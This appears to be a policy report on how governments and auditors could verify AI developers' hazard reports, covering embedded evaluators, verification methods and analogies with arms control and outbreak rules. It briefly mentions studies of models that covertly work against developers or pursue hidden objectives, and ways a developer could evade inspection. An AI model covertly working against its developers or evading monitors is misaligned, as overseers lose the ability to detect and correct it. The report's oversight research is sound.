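An embedded evaluator can look for things that were never logged by asking staff what they tested and what worried them. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would bring in embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same for his company, with "employee-like access". The two companies have since taken different approaches.

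Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, and METR may publicly question a redaction. Two other evaluators, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and Accenture's AI business Faculty, have more limited access and publication rights.

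OpenAI's programme began a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four evaluators, all research organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the evaluators will receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. The blogger thezvi explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms differ a good deal.

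| Evaluator | Task | Length | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks and publish the results | No end date announced | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months | May not publish what staff say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
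| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not announced | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, perhaps eight more in 2027 | May not publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Not announced | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

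OpenAI's evaluators can't read Slack, the messaging service its staff use, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that the industry has no standards for this work yet, and that it expects its relationships with evaluators to deepen.

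These limits are a bigger problem for finding out what a company has left unreported than for studying a model. A tester who sees something alarming will probably message a colleague before anyone writes a formal record. Thezvi also points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. In the server-software case, an evaluator with a narrow assignment might never open the security tests, while METR's team at Anthropic would at least be free to ask about them.

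The best evidence of what inside access can reveal comes from an 11-week METR investigation at Anthropic that began before the September pledges. It covered unreleased models, which no outsider could have tested. Its main finding, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR also compared the company's public statements with its private ones. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, which Brinsa (2026) quotes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and judged it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of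 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and also found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic gave METR the private version of the report, so no one had hidden a record. But the public had received a more confident statement than the company's own analysis supported, and only someone who could read both would have noticed. The case also suggests that auditors and developers will often disagree about whether there is a hazard to report, even when they have the same evidence.

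The public can't easily check METR's work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes checking harder but argued that publishing the details could give others a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). He may well be right, but other governments still have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR has to rely on Anthropic to have shown it everything relevant. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in 2025, all the non-public evidence it received came from the company, as internal documents, written answers and interviews.

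### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

An evaluator who finds a hidden hazard must also be willing to report it. METR takes no money from developers for its assessments, but its *Featured Research* discloses that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to, and free use of, their models. METR could hardly do the work without this access, which helps to explain the "soft pressure" that one of its staff described to California legislators. Reuters found that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

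Other evaluators have closer business ties. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation and already ran a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody embedded in a laboratory should have other significant business with it. Goodfire reportedly turned down OpenAI's offer to discuss buying it for more than $5 billion. The refusal suggests that Goodfire is independent, but the price shows how much money is at stake.

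METR's record gives some reassurance. In May 2026, METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and concluded that it did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave METR deeper access afterwards. However, criticising a company's published argument is a much smaller step than accusing the company of concealing a danger, and no embedded evaluator has yet had to decide whether to make such an accusation.

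California's expert panel would have the state license auditors and revoke the licences of those who lose their independence. It also suggests that officials assign auditors to companies. Together, these measures would weaken a developer's power to pick a friendly auditor, but they wouldn't settle who pays. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the panel wants a surcharge on the fees companies pay to auditors, but the money would go to a public computing service. Funding the audits through a levy on developers would do more for independence. Even an auditor assigned by the state might not be enough for an international body, because the state itself may want the hazard hidden.

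### Repeated tests and people outside the company

Outside testers can produce a second list of hazards to compare with the developer's own. Ecologists make a similar comparison to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, catch a second batch later, and see what share of the second batch is marked.

Suppose a developer has reported 30 hazards. Outside testers who haven't seen that list find 20, of which 12 are on it. The list therefore contains 60% of the hazards the testers found. If it also contains 60% of all the hazards, there are about 50 in total, and the developer has left about 20 unreported. The estimate can't show whether the developer withheld those 20 or never found them, and it is probably too low, since some hazards are easy to find and will appear on both lists. But it is the closest outsiders can get to measuring completeness without reading the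 developer's records.

The testers would need access to the unreleased model, which today only the developer or its government can arrange. They would also need good tests. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that results become less reliable as testers move from a single model to several agents working together.

People affected by a hazard sometimes discover it first, as Hugging Face did, though the Australian government learned of its breach only from OpenAI. In the server-software case, the software's maintainers might find the same flaws independently, but they would not learn that the developer had known about them for months. If criminals later used the flaws, investigators could work back from the attacks and demand the developer's logs. This makes the developer more likely to be caught, but only after servers have been attacked.

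### Six layers of verification

Governments that distrust each other need verification methods that work even against a state determined to cheat. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent layers of verification, three for monitoring chips and three for monitoring people. They designed these layers to check compliance with rules on models, data and code, so the third column below is this report's extension of their scheme to hazard reports.

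| Layer | How it works | Could it reveal a withheld hazard? | What existed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of what they run | Perhaps, if it exposed an undeclared test | Some versions were commonplace, but not secure enough for this use |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with what the developer declared | Perhaps, for the same reason | Needed research and new equipment |
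| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total use, and trusted computers repeat some of the declared work | Rarely, since most tests are small | Needed research and new equipment |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Yes, if someone who knows comes forward | Nearly ready to use |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their accounts | Yes, if someone talks or the accounts conflict | Simple, with precedents in other fields |
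| National intelligence | Agencies spy on people and communications | Yes, but others may not be able to confirm it | Long-established methods |

The sensor layer relies on compute accounting. An inspector calculates how many hours of chip time a data centre could have supplied, the developer declares how it used them, and the inspector reruns a sample of the declared jobs to check whether they take as long as claimed. If the declared jobs use up nearly all the hours, too few are left for a large secret training run.

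A secret test uses much less compute than a training run. A data centre with 10,000 chips supplies 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. Even if the accounting were accurate to within 1%, 216,000 chip-hours could go unexplained. A test that used 100 chips for a week would take only 16,800 chip-hours, so a dozen such tests could fit within the margin of error. Compute accounting would be a useful check on the regular declarations that a scientific panel wants, because it could expose an undeclared training run, but it would be much less useful for finding a missing hazard report.

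It also works only for chips that the inspectors know about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because developers may soon be able to spread one training run over many small sites. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in, but Scher and Thiergart think the vast majority of the methods they reviewed would first need years of research. Baker and colleagues also expect that a determined state could evade the chip-based layers until engineers make substantial progress.

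### Staff who speak up

Confidential reports by staff seem the most likely of the methods governments could use soon to expose a hidden hazard, because staff can describe a finding that nobody logged. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. Baker and colleagues are more doubtful, and point out that success depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are.

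A rough calculation supports them. If each person who knows about a withheld hazard has a 2% chance of reporting it within a year, independently of the others, a hazard known to 30 people has about a 45% chance of being reported in that time. For five people the chance is about 10%. With the costs of 20 and 100 used earlier, a developer would do better by staying silent only if fewer than a dozen people knew. It might keep the server flaws within that limit by telling the testers involved not to discuss them with anyone.

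In practice, people's willingness to speak is not independent, because they all see what happens to the first person who does. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the team that investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputes Balesni and Korbak's account and says that all three employees broke its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, hazards are less likely to be detected, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

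California's expert panel wants to extend existing protections for AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees. Contractors matter because an outside testing company may be the first to see a hazard. These protections would not help someone who told an international body about flaws their own government wanted to keep secret, since the government could treat the disclosure as a crime. Baker and colleagues consider how a programme might shield whistleblowers from their own state, which would probably require other countries to offer them refuge.

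An auditor could also ask every tester to sign a quarterly statement that they know of no serious hazard missing from the developer's list. This would cost almost nothing and need no new technology. To hide a hazard, a manager would have to persuade every tester who knew about it to lie in writing.

### A trial with planted hazards

Nobody appears to have measured how often auditors find hazards that a developer is trying to hide. In a related experiment, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only question the model as a customer would, did not.

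A similar trial could test audits of records. A neutral organiser would write 40 convincing records of serious but invented hazards that pose no real danger, such as flaws in software made for the trial. The developer's staff would then hide them as a dishonest company might. They could label some as routine, delete some from the log, discuss some only in private messages, and run some tests on machines outside the main system. Auditors would know that the developer might be hiding something, but not how much or where.

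If auditors found 30 of 40 planted hazards, their detection rate would be 75%, with a margin of error from roughly 60% to 86%. An auditor who later found six real unreported hazards at a similar company could use that rate to estimate that about eight existed, provided that the planted hazards had been about as hard to find as the real ones. A regulator could compare the rate with the chance of detection needed to make reporting a better choice than concealment.

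The organiser could also run the trial with two teams, one with the access METR has at Anthropic and the other on the terms OpenAI set in November. If the first team found 30 planted hazards and the second found 20, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and OpenAI's critics would have good evidence that access to staff and their messages matters. If both teams found 30, OpenAI could fairly argue that narrower access is enough. The hazards hidden outside the log would be the most informative, because sampling the official records could never reveal them.

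## Can a report be checked without exposing secrets?

An inspector who reads a developer's test logs to check a hazard report will also see secrets such as how the developer trains its models and who its customers are. Governments have had a similar problem with weapons inspections for about a century. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though arms races cost both sides money.

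### The trade-off between transparency and security

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm and another wants to be sure that it hasn't. Inspections have to reveal enough that a cheat would probably get caught, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the agreement. If no level of openness meets both conditions, the two states can't reach an agreement even if both want one.

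In the model, the two states could always reach a deal if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, because the suspected state could open up further. Deals can fail when other secrets are "colocated" with what the inspectors need to see. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and which spies could count from outside. They failed to limit armies and air forces, where limits would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

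In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile facilities at any time, then decided it couldn't accept the same inspections at home. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles relied on narrower inspections. American officials had devised a sensor for a missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

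AI hazards can't be seen from outside, so inspectors checking a report could also see secrets kept nearby. Most of those secrets belong to companies, which may make inspections easier to agree on, because Coe and Vaynman expect states to accept inspections of civilian sites more readily than of military ones. But almost all technology has both military and civilian uses, as Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception*. The ability to find software flaws also has both.

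Checking hazard reports may require fairly little openness, since even a modest chance of being caught hiding a hazard can make reporting the better option. The bigger problem is keeping that openness from exposing secrets. A missile inspector can confirm that a missile exists without seeing its blueprint, but an inspector confirming a software flaw may have to see the same details an attacker would want.

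### Four kinds of secret

| Kind of secret | Example in the server-software case | Who would gain from a leak | How long it stays sensitive | Suitable protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | How the developer trained the model | Competitors | Perhaps a year or two | Confidentiality agreements, and test results without the training details |
| State secret | Which government systems run the software | Rival states | Often decades | Inspectors whom both sides accept, and covers over unrelated material |
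| Personal data | Testers' names, or users' conversations in the logs | Fraudsters, or managers looking for whoever talked | A lifetime | Removing names before anyone outside reads the records |
| Information hazard | The flaws themselves | Any attacker | Until servers have the fix | As few copies as possible |

A confidentiality agreement protects a trade secret quite well, because the owner can sue a competitor that uses the secret, but it gives almost no protection against a criminal who learns of an unpatched software flaw. Some information also needs to stay secret for longer. A software flaw loses most of its danger once people install the fix, but instructions for making a pathogen could stay dangerous indefinitely.

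Governments can misuse secrecy labels, for instance by classifying flaws they want to exploit as state secrets. An inspector would therefore need a way to check whether a label is justified without reading everything it covers.

### The chemical weapons rules

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a detailed answer to this problem. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and visit ordinary chemical plants as well as military sites. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, a sensitive document is handled like this:

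1. The OPCW asks for the minimum it needs, and the state marks what it considers confidential.
2. Staff grade the document's sensitivity and store it, as far as possible, in a form that doesn't directly identify the plant. Papers needed only for inspecting one plant can stay there under lock and key.
3. Only staff who need the document for their work may read it. The state gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee receives clearance to see its secrets.
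4. Inspectors write down only facts relevant to compliance. If necessary, staff make the report less sensitive before it goes to other countries.
5. Staff sign secrecy agreements that run until five years after they leave.
6. If a state alleges a leak, the director-general must promptly investigate. Staff who broke the rules face discipline and, in serious cases, can lose their immunity from prosecution.

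According to the OPCW's *Confidentiality Supplement* (2008), staff grading a document consider how much damage its disclosure could do and how much advantage it could give a particular person or state. An AI body could use the same criteria.

The rules protect secrets from the public more than from other governments, because members routinely receive each other's annual declarations. The OPCW also accepts no liability for leaks by its staff. An AI developer with training methods worth billions of dollars might reasonably want a compensation fund before it let inspectors in.

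The convention also lets a member demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory. The inspected state may have only 12 hours' notice of the location before the team reaches the country, and no inspector may be a national of either state. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out these rules, which also let the host protect unrelated secrets through "managed access". The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit chemical analysis to checking whether a listed chemical is present, or ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings to enter instead of entering all of them.

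In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it shielded is unrelated to the suspected violation, perhaps by lifting part of a cover. It can't use secrecy to hide a violation. An AI developer could similarly hide its training code and customer records while inspectors checked the security tests, if it offered other evidence that the hidden files contained no unreported hazards.

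Two of these rules would need changing for AI. The first lets the host log off its computers, which protects a chemical plant's secrets without defeating the inspection but would hide what AI inspectors come to see. The second gives the host up to 108 hours after the team arrives to let it in. Traces of a chemical can be hard to remove in that time, but someone could delete a log in seconds, so developers would need tamper-evident logs before any inspection began. No country appears ever to have demanded a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well these rules would work between hostile governments.

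### Nuclear and European secrecy rules

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has stricter rules on sharing information. Its 1960s inspection system, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), bars staff from disclosing commercial or industrial secrets. With few exceptions, the agency may not give any state information from its inspections. Its governing board may see specific details only as far as the agency's work requires. The agency may publish summary lists of what it is monitoring if the board agrees, but publishing anything more also requires the consent of every state directly concerned.

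If an AI body copied that rule exactly, a government could veto a warning about a model from one of its own companies. A treaty should therefore let the body send a short warning without the government's permission, even if the details stay secret.

The details need not leave the developer's premises. Companies can ask the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, not to have particular information physically sent to the IAEA. The NRC weighs their competitive position against the US promise to cooperate with inspectors. Inspectors can examine such information on site. In the server-software case, an inspector could watch the developer demonstrate a flaw on an isolated machine and leave with only a signed statement that the flaw was real.

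European regulators must follow Article 78 of the AI Act, which protects trade secrets, source code and national security. They may request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess a risk or use their powers, and they must keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it. Article 78 doesn't limit their powers to exchange information and spread warnings, so a regulator couldn't cite it as a reason to say nothing about the server flaws.

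A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that the article favours companies, because "strictly necessary" is a hard standard for regulators to meet, while a company can often obstruct access just by claiming a trade secret. Legislators could reduce the imbalance by making companies give a reason for each item they withhold and letting an independent official inspect a sample. Deletion leaves less to steal, but if the regulator held the only copy, scientists who later doubted its conclusion would have nothing to re-examine.

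### When inspections leak

The most damaging known case is Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, a United Nations commission, UNSCOM, searched the country for banned weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman, the US Central Intelligence Agency penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but a visit would also reveal how his guards protected him. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors at such sites. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war.

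A government that kept inspectors away from an AI developer might likewise have reasons other than hiding an unreported hazard. The chemical weapons rule that a host must offer alternative evidence would help here because it gives an honest government a way to answer that suspicion.

The OPCW has also had security problems. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers trying to break into its wireless network from a car parked near its headquarters. In 2020 the organisation concluded that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality over its investigation of a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria. The inspectors disputed the official findings about the attack, so secrecy rules can restrain scientific disagreement as well as spying.

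Some complaints concern what inspectors choose to publish rather than leaks or theft. In 2021 an Iranian official said the IAEA put too much detail in its reports, according to Iran's state news agency (IRNA, 2021). The known cases of spying are few for so many decades of inspections, but successful spying goes undetected, so the true number is probably higher.

### Competition law

Competition law can make it illegal for rivals to share sensitive business figures, even if they never discuss prices. In the 1990s the European courts upheld a ban on the exchange of detailed sales data between tractor makers in Britain. Because the market had few sellers, each company could use the data to follow its rivals' sales closely.

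A warning that models of a certain strength can find flaws in server software is unlikely to break competition law. Developers would take a greater legal risk if they directly exchanged quarterly figures on computing power or future training runs. A court might also see a joint promise to hold back models as an agreement to restrict supply. It would be safer for each company to receive the warning and decide for itself whether to delay a model, or for a government to order the delay.

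US authorities used to tell health-care companies that they would not normally object to the sharing of price and cost data if an outside party collected the figures, the data was more than three months old, at least five companies contributed to each statistic and none accounted for more than a quarter of it. The authorities withdrew this guidance in 2023, but it is still a sensible starting point for AI declarations. A scientific panel might struggle to meet the last condition, because one or two companies could account for well over a quarter of all frontier computing power.

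Legislators could also write an exemption. Congress did so in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats, in a law set to expire after ten years.

### Running a test on hidden data

Engineers have developed ways to check a claim without showing the checker the underlying data. One is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. An inspector could use one to test a secret model with secret questions:

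1. The inspector and the developer agree on a test program, and both read its code.
2. The developer loads its model in encrypted form, and the inspector does the same with the questions.
3. The enclave runs the program, and the chip signs a statement identifying exactly which program it ran.
4. Only the agreed result comes out, such as a score or a yes or no.

The test hides the model from the inspector and the questions from the developer, so the developer can't train the model to pass. But the developer could load a less dangerous model than the one its staff use. The inspector would need separate evidence that the tested model is the one in use.

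Cloud companies already sell enclaves to protect customers' data, but enclaves offer much weaker protection against a data centre owner who wants to cheat. In October 2025, academic researchers with physical access to recent Intel and AMD processors extracted secrets from their enclaves using equipment costing less than $1,000. A government inspecting a rival's data centre would also have to trust whoever made the chips.

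Baker and colleagues therefore suggest building small computing clusters that both sides can physically guard, and scanning chips to check that they match an agreed design. Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would first have ongoing physical access to the chips, and tamper-resistant monitoring would be developed later. For now, enclaves are ready for cooperative tests between a developer and an evaluator, but not for checks on a hostile state.

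### Proving a claim without showing the data

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose a colour-blind inspector holds two balls that look identical to her, and a developer claims that they are different colours. She puts them behind her back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks the developer whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, the developer would have to guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers she can be confident that the colours differ, though she still doesn't know what colour either ball is.

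Mathematical versions of this kind of check work on computer records. A developer could prove that a test log it had previously locked contains exactly nine entries marked "serious" without showing anyone the entries. The proof would confirm the count but wouldn't reveal whether a tester had marked a tenth hazard as routine or had never logged it.

Some cryptocurrencies already rely on these proofs, and counting entries in a log would take fairly little computation. Proving how a large AI model behaved is much slower. In 2024, researchers at the University of Waterloo needed up to 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had carried out a single run correctly. Frontier models are much larger, and a safety test can involve thousands of runs.

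### Adding up figures that nobody reveals

Secure aggregation lets companies calculate a total without disclosing their individual numbers. Suppose firms A, B and C had 4, 9 and 2 incidents in a quarter. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one firm adds to its figure and the other subtracts. Here the masks are 20 for A and B, 35 for A and C, and 50 for B and C.

| Firm | Incidents | Masks | Figure the firm sends |
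|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +20, +35 | 59 |
| B | 9 | −20, +50 | 39 |
| C | 2 | −35, −50 | −83 |
| Total | 15 | 0 | 15 |

The masks cancel, so the office receiving the figures learns that there were 15 incidents but can't tell how many each firm had. Real systems pick masks from an enormous range, so the originals can't be inferred from the figures sent. This technology is the most mature of the three. Google has used it to combine data from phones, and in 2017 more than 100 employers in the Boston area used a related method to calculate pay gaps without revealing their payrolls.

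It works much less well with three companies. Firm B can subtract its own 9 incidents from the total of 15 and learn that the other two had 6 between them. If firm A has publicly announced its 4 incidents, B also knows that C had 2. Any two of the firms could work out the third's figure by sharing their own.

The office could publish a range instead. If it reported "between 10 and 20", firm B would learn only that its rivals had between 1 and 11. The office could also add a random error to the total, as statisticians do to protect individuals in large surveys. But under a common standard of privacy, hiding whether one firm had 9 incidents or none would typically require an error of about 13 in either direction, which would make a total of 15 almost meaningless.

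Masks also hide false figures. If firm B reported 5 incidents instead of 9, the total would be 11 and nobody could tell from the numbers that it was wrong. An auditor would have to check each firm's count against that firm's records before the firm added its masks. With so few frontier developers, it may be simpler to let a trusted office see the individual figures and publish only broad ranges.

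### Evidence that readers can't examine

A scientific panel should normally cite evidence that other scientists can check. If it relied on secret test results, readers would have to take its word for them, which is what critics of an official version of the science fear. At least three approaches can reduce this problem.

| Method | What others could check | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
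| Delayed publication | The full evidence, but later | Software flaws that have been fixed, and trade secrets that have gone out of date | Governments may act on a mistake in the meantime |
| Restricted annex | The full evidence, for a few approved experts | State secrets, and dangers that won't fade | Everyone else has to trust those experts, and more people could leak it |
| Independent replication | Whether another team got the same result | Tests of what a model can do | The second team needs access to the model and may share the first team's blind spots |

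Replication seems the best choice for most findings about AI models. Two teams could run separate tests, and the panel could report that both found the same danger without publishing the instructions for either test. It could publish the full evidence later if that became safe. If publication might never be safe, as with a pathogen recipe, a restricted annex may be the only way for outsiders to examine the evidence.

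The UN panel has no procedure for receiving secrets, so it is poorly placed to keep a confidential annex. National AI institutes or a treaty body could hold the evidence instead, and approved experts could read it there. Those experts should be free to say publicly that they disagree with a finding, even if they can't explain every reason. The panel could also mark whether each finding rests on public evidence, confidential replication or the developer's word alone. Governments could then give more weight to a result that two teams had confirmed than to one that only the developer had seen.

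### What a panel could say about the server flaws

Before the software's maintainers issued a fix, the panel could safely publish something like this:

> **Illustration: a notice before the fix**
>
> A general-purpose AI model has found serious flaws in widely used server software. Two independent teams have confirmed them. The panel knows of no attack that has used them. The maintainers are preparing a fix, and organisations that run servers should be ready to install it quickly. The panel will publish more when it is safe.

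The notice omits the names of the software, the developer and the model, the type of flaw and the way the model found it, because each of these would narrow an attacker's search. If 40 products fit the description "widely used server software", adding that the flaws affect encrypted connections might leave an attacker only three to search. Even the short notice would prompt some people to look for the flaws, so the panel should probably hold it until the fix is nearly ready, unless attacks have already begun.

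Once most servers had the fix, the panel could name the software and report how severe the flaws were and how long the model took to find them. Other scientists could then try to reproduce the result on old copies of the software. The panel would never need to publish the developer's training methods or the testers' names.

### A pilot that could settle the question

Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and red teams, groups of experts who try to defeat the protections. A useful pilot would measure how many false or incomplete reports inspectors caught and how many secrets leaked.

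A test could build on the trial of planted hazards suggested for auditors by adding 60 invented secrets to the developer's records, such as training methods, customer names and flaws in software written for the trial. Inspectors would check the reports under several levels of access. Afterwards, a separate team playing a rival state would receive everything the inspectors wrote down or took away and try to reconstruct the secrets. One inspector should secretly work for the rival team, because roughly this happened in Iraq.

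The results might look like this:

| Access | Missing hazards found | Secrets the rival team recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers only | 10% | 0% |
| Agreed tests in an enclave | 35% | 3% |
| Managed access to logs and staff | 70% | 8% |
| Unrestricted access | 90% | 60% |

These figures are invented, but they show how a pilot could help governments weigh Coe and Vaynman's trade-off and decide how much access to give inspectors. Suppose governments wanted inspectors to find at least half of the missing hazards and could tolerate losing a tenth of the secrets. Managed access would meet both conditions. If no level of access did, the critics would be right that current protections are inadequate, at least for checks this thorough.

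Planting more secrets gives a more precise estimate of how many would leak. If the rival team recovered none out of 20, the true rate of loss could still plausibly be as high as 14%, whereas with none out of 60 the upper limit falls to about 5%. A single leaked pathogen recipe should count as a failure even if everything else stayed safe, because some secrets would matter far more than others. The organisers should give the same material to a new rival team a year later, because a stronger AI model might reconstruct secrets from notes that looked harmless the first time.

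## Do states report emergencies in time? Disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents

A pilot can measure what inspectors find, but not whether governments will warn each other when doing so could harm their own interests. The best evidence on that comes from two promises governments have already made. They must tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about dangerous outbreaks within a day of assessing them, and tell each other about nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across a border.

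### How the outbreak rules work

WHO's *International Health Regulations* legally bind 196 countries. The current text, printed in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), defines an event as an outbreak of disease or "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease". A government may therefore have to report before anyone falls ill, so the rules cover hazards as well as incidents.

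A report travels like this:

1. A clinic or local health office notices something unusual and passes it up to the national government, which should be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours.
2. Officials ask four questions. Is the impact on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries? Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?
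3. If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. Smallpox, SARS, polio from a wild virus and new types of human flu skip the questions, and even one case requires a report.
4. The government keeps sending details, such as laboratory results and the number of deaths.

The 24 hours start when officials have assessed the event, not when a doctor first sees a strange case. Officials who don't want to report can therefore delay by continuing to assess it, much as an AI developer could by ordering more tests.

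The WHO may use reports from newspapers, doctors or any other source without waiting for a government to notify it, but it must then ask the government concerned to confirm them. The government must reply within 24 hours with whatever information it has. Other countries must tell the WHO, within 24 hours where practicable, if they find cases that came from abroad.

If a government refuses the WHO's offer of help and the danger is large enough, the WHO should share what it knows with other countries. Otherwise it generally doesn't share official notifications with other governments until it has confirmed international spread, declared an emergency or found that the country can't contain the outbreak. It has no right to send investigators without the government's consent. KFF's *The International Health Regulations and the U.S.* notes that there is no mechanism to enforce compliance.

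### SARS and COVID-19

The first known SARS patients fell ill in the Chinese province of Guangdong in mid-November 2002. China sent the WHO its first official report almost three months later, on 11 February 2003, after rumours of a strange epidemic had got out. The regulations of the time covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China wasn't breaking them.

Officials in Beijing went on understating the number of SARS cases until April, when Jiang Yanyong, a military surgeon, told journalists that the city's hospitals were treating far more. On 20 April the government removed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing, and raised the city's official count almost tenfold. SARS killed nearly 800 people worldwide. In 2005 governments rewrote the regulations to cover any dangerous event and to let the WHO act on unofficial reports.

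COVID-19 tested the new version of the rules. On 30 December 2019, health officials in Wuhan sent hospitals an internal notice about unexplained pneumonia, and the notice soon leaked online. The WHO learned of the outbreak the next day from the city health commission's website and a mailing list for disease specialists, not from a notification by the Chinese government. It asked China for confirmation on 1 January 2020 and received details on 3 January, later than the rules allow.

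This was still much faster than in 2003. But China was slower to share the information that other countries needed next. Chinese laboratories had the virus's genetic sequence for days before a scientist published it on 11 January without official permission. The government did not confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January.

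The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by the former heads of government Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, reviewed these events in May 2021. It found that the alert system was too slow for a fast-moving respiratory virus, that the regulations hindered quick action more than they helped it, and that the WHO could have declared the emergency about a week earlier. It was just as critical of the many governments that then waited to see what would happen, and it called February 2020 a lost month. A faster warning would have helped only countries that were prepared to act on it.

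The panel wanted the WHO to be able to publish information about dangerous outbreaks without a government's approval, and to investigate anywhere at short notice. Governments gave it neither power when they amended the regulations in 2024. The WHO still has to consult a government before it shares information about an outbreak there, and investigators still need an invitation.

### Delays across many outbreaks

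Two notorious epidemics may not be typical, since few people hear about an outbreak that a government reports quickly and contains. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* examined 296 outbreaks reported between 2017 and 2019.

| | Low-income countries | Middle- and high-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to detect the outbreak | 9 days | 8 days |
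| Median time to notify | 3 days | 2 days |
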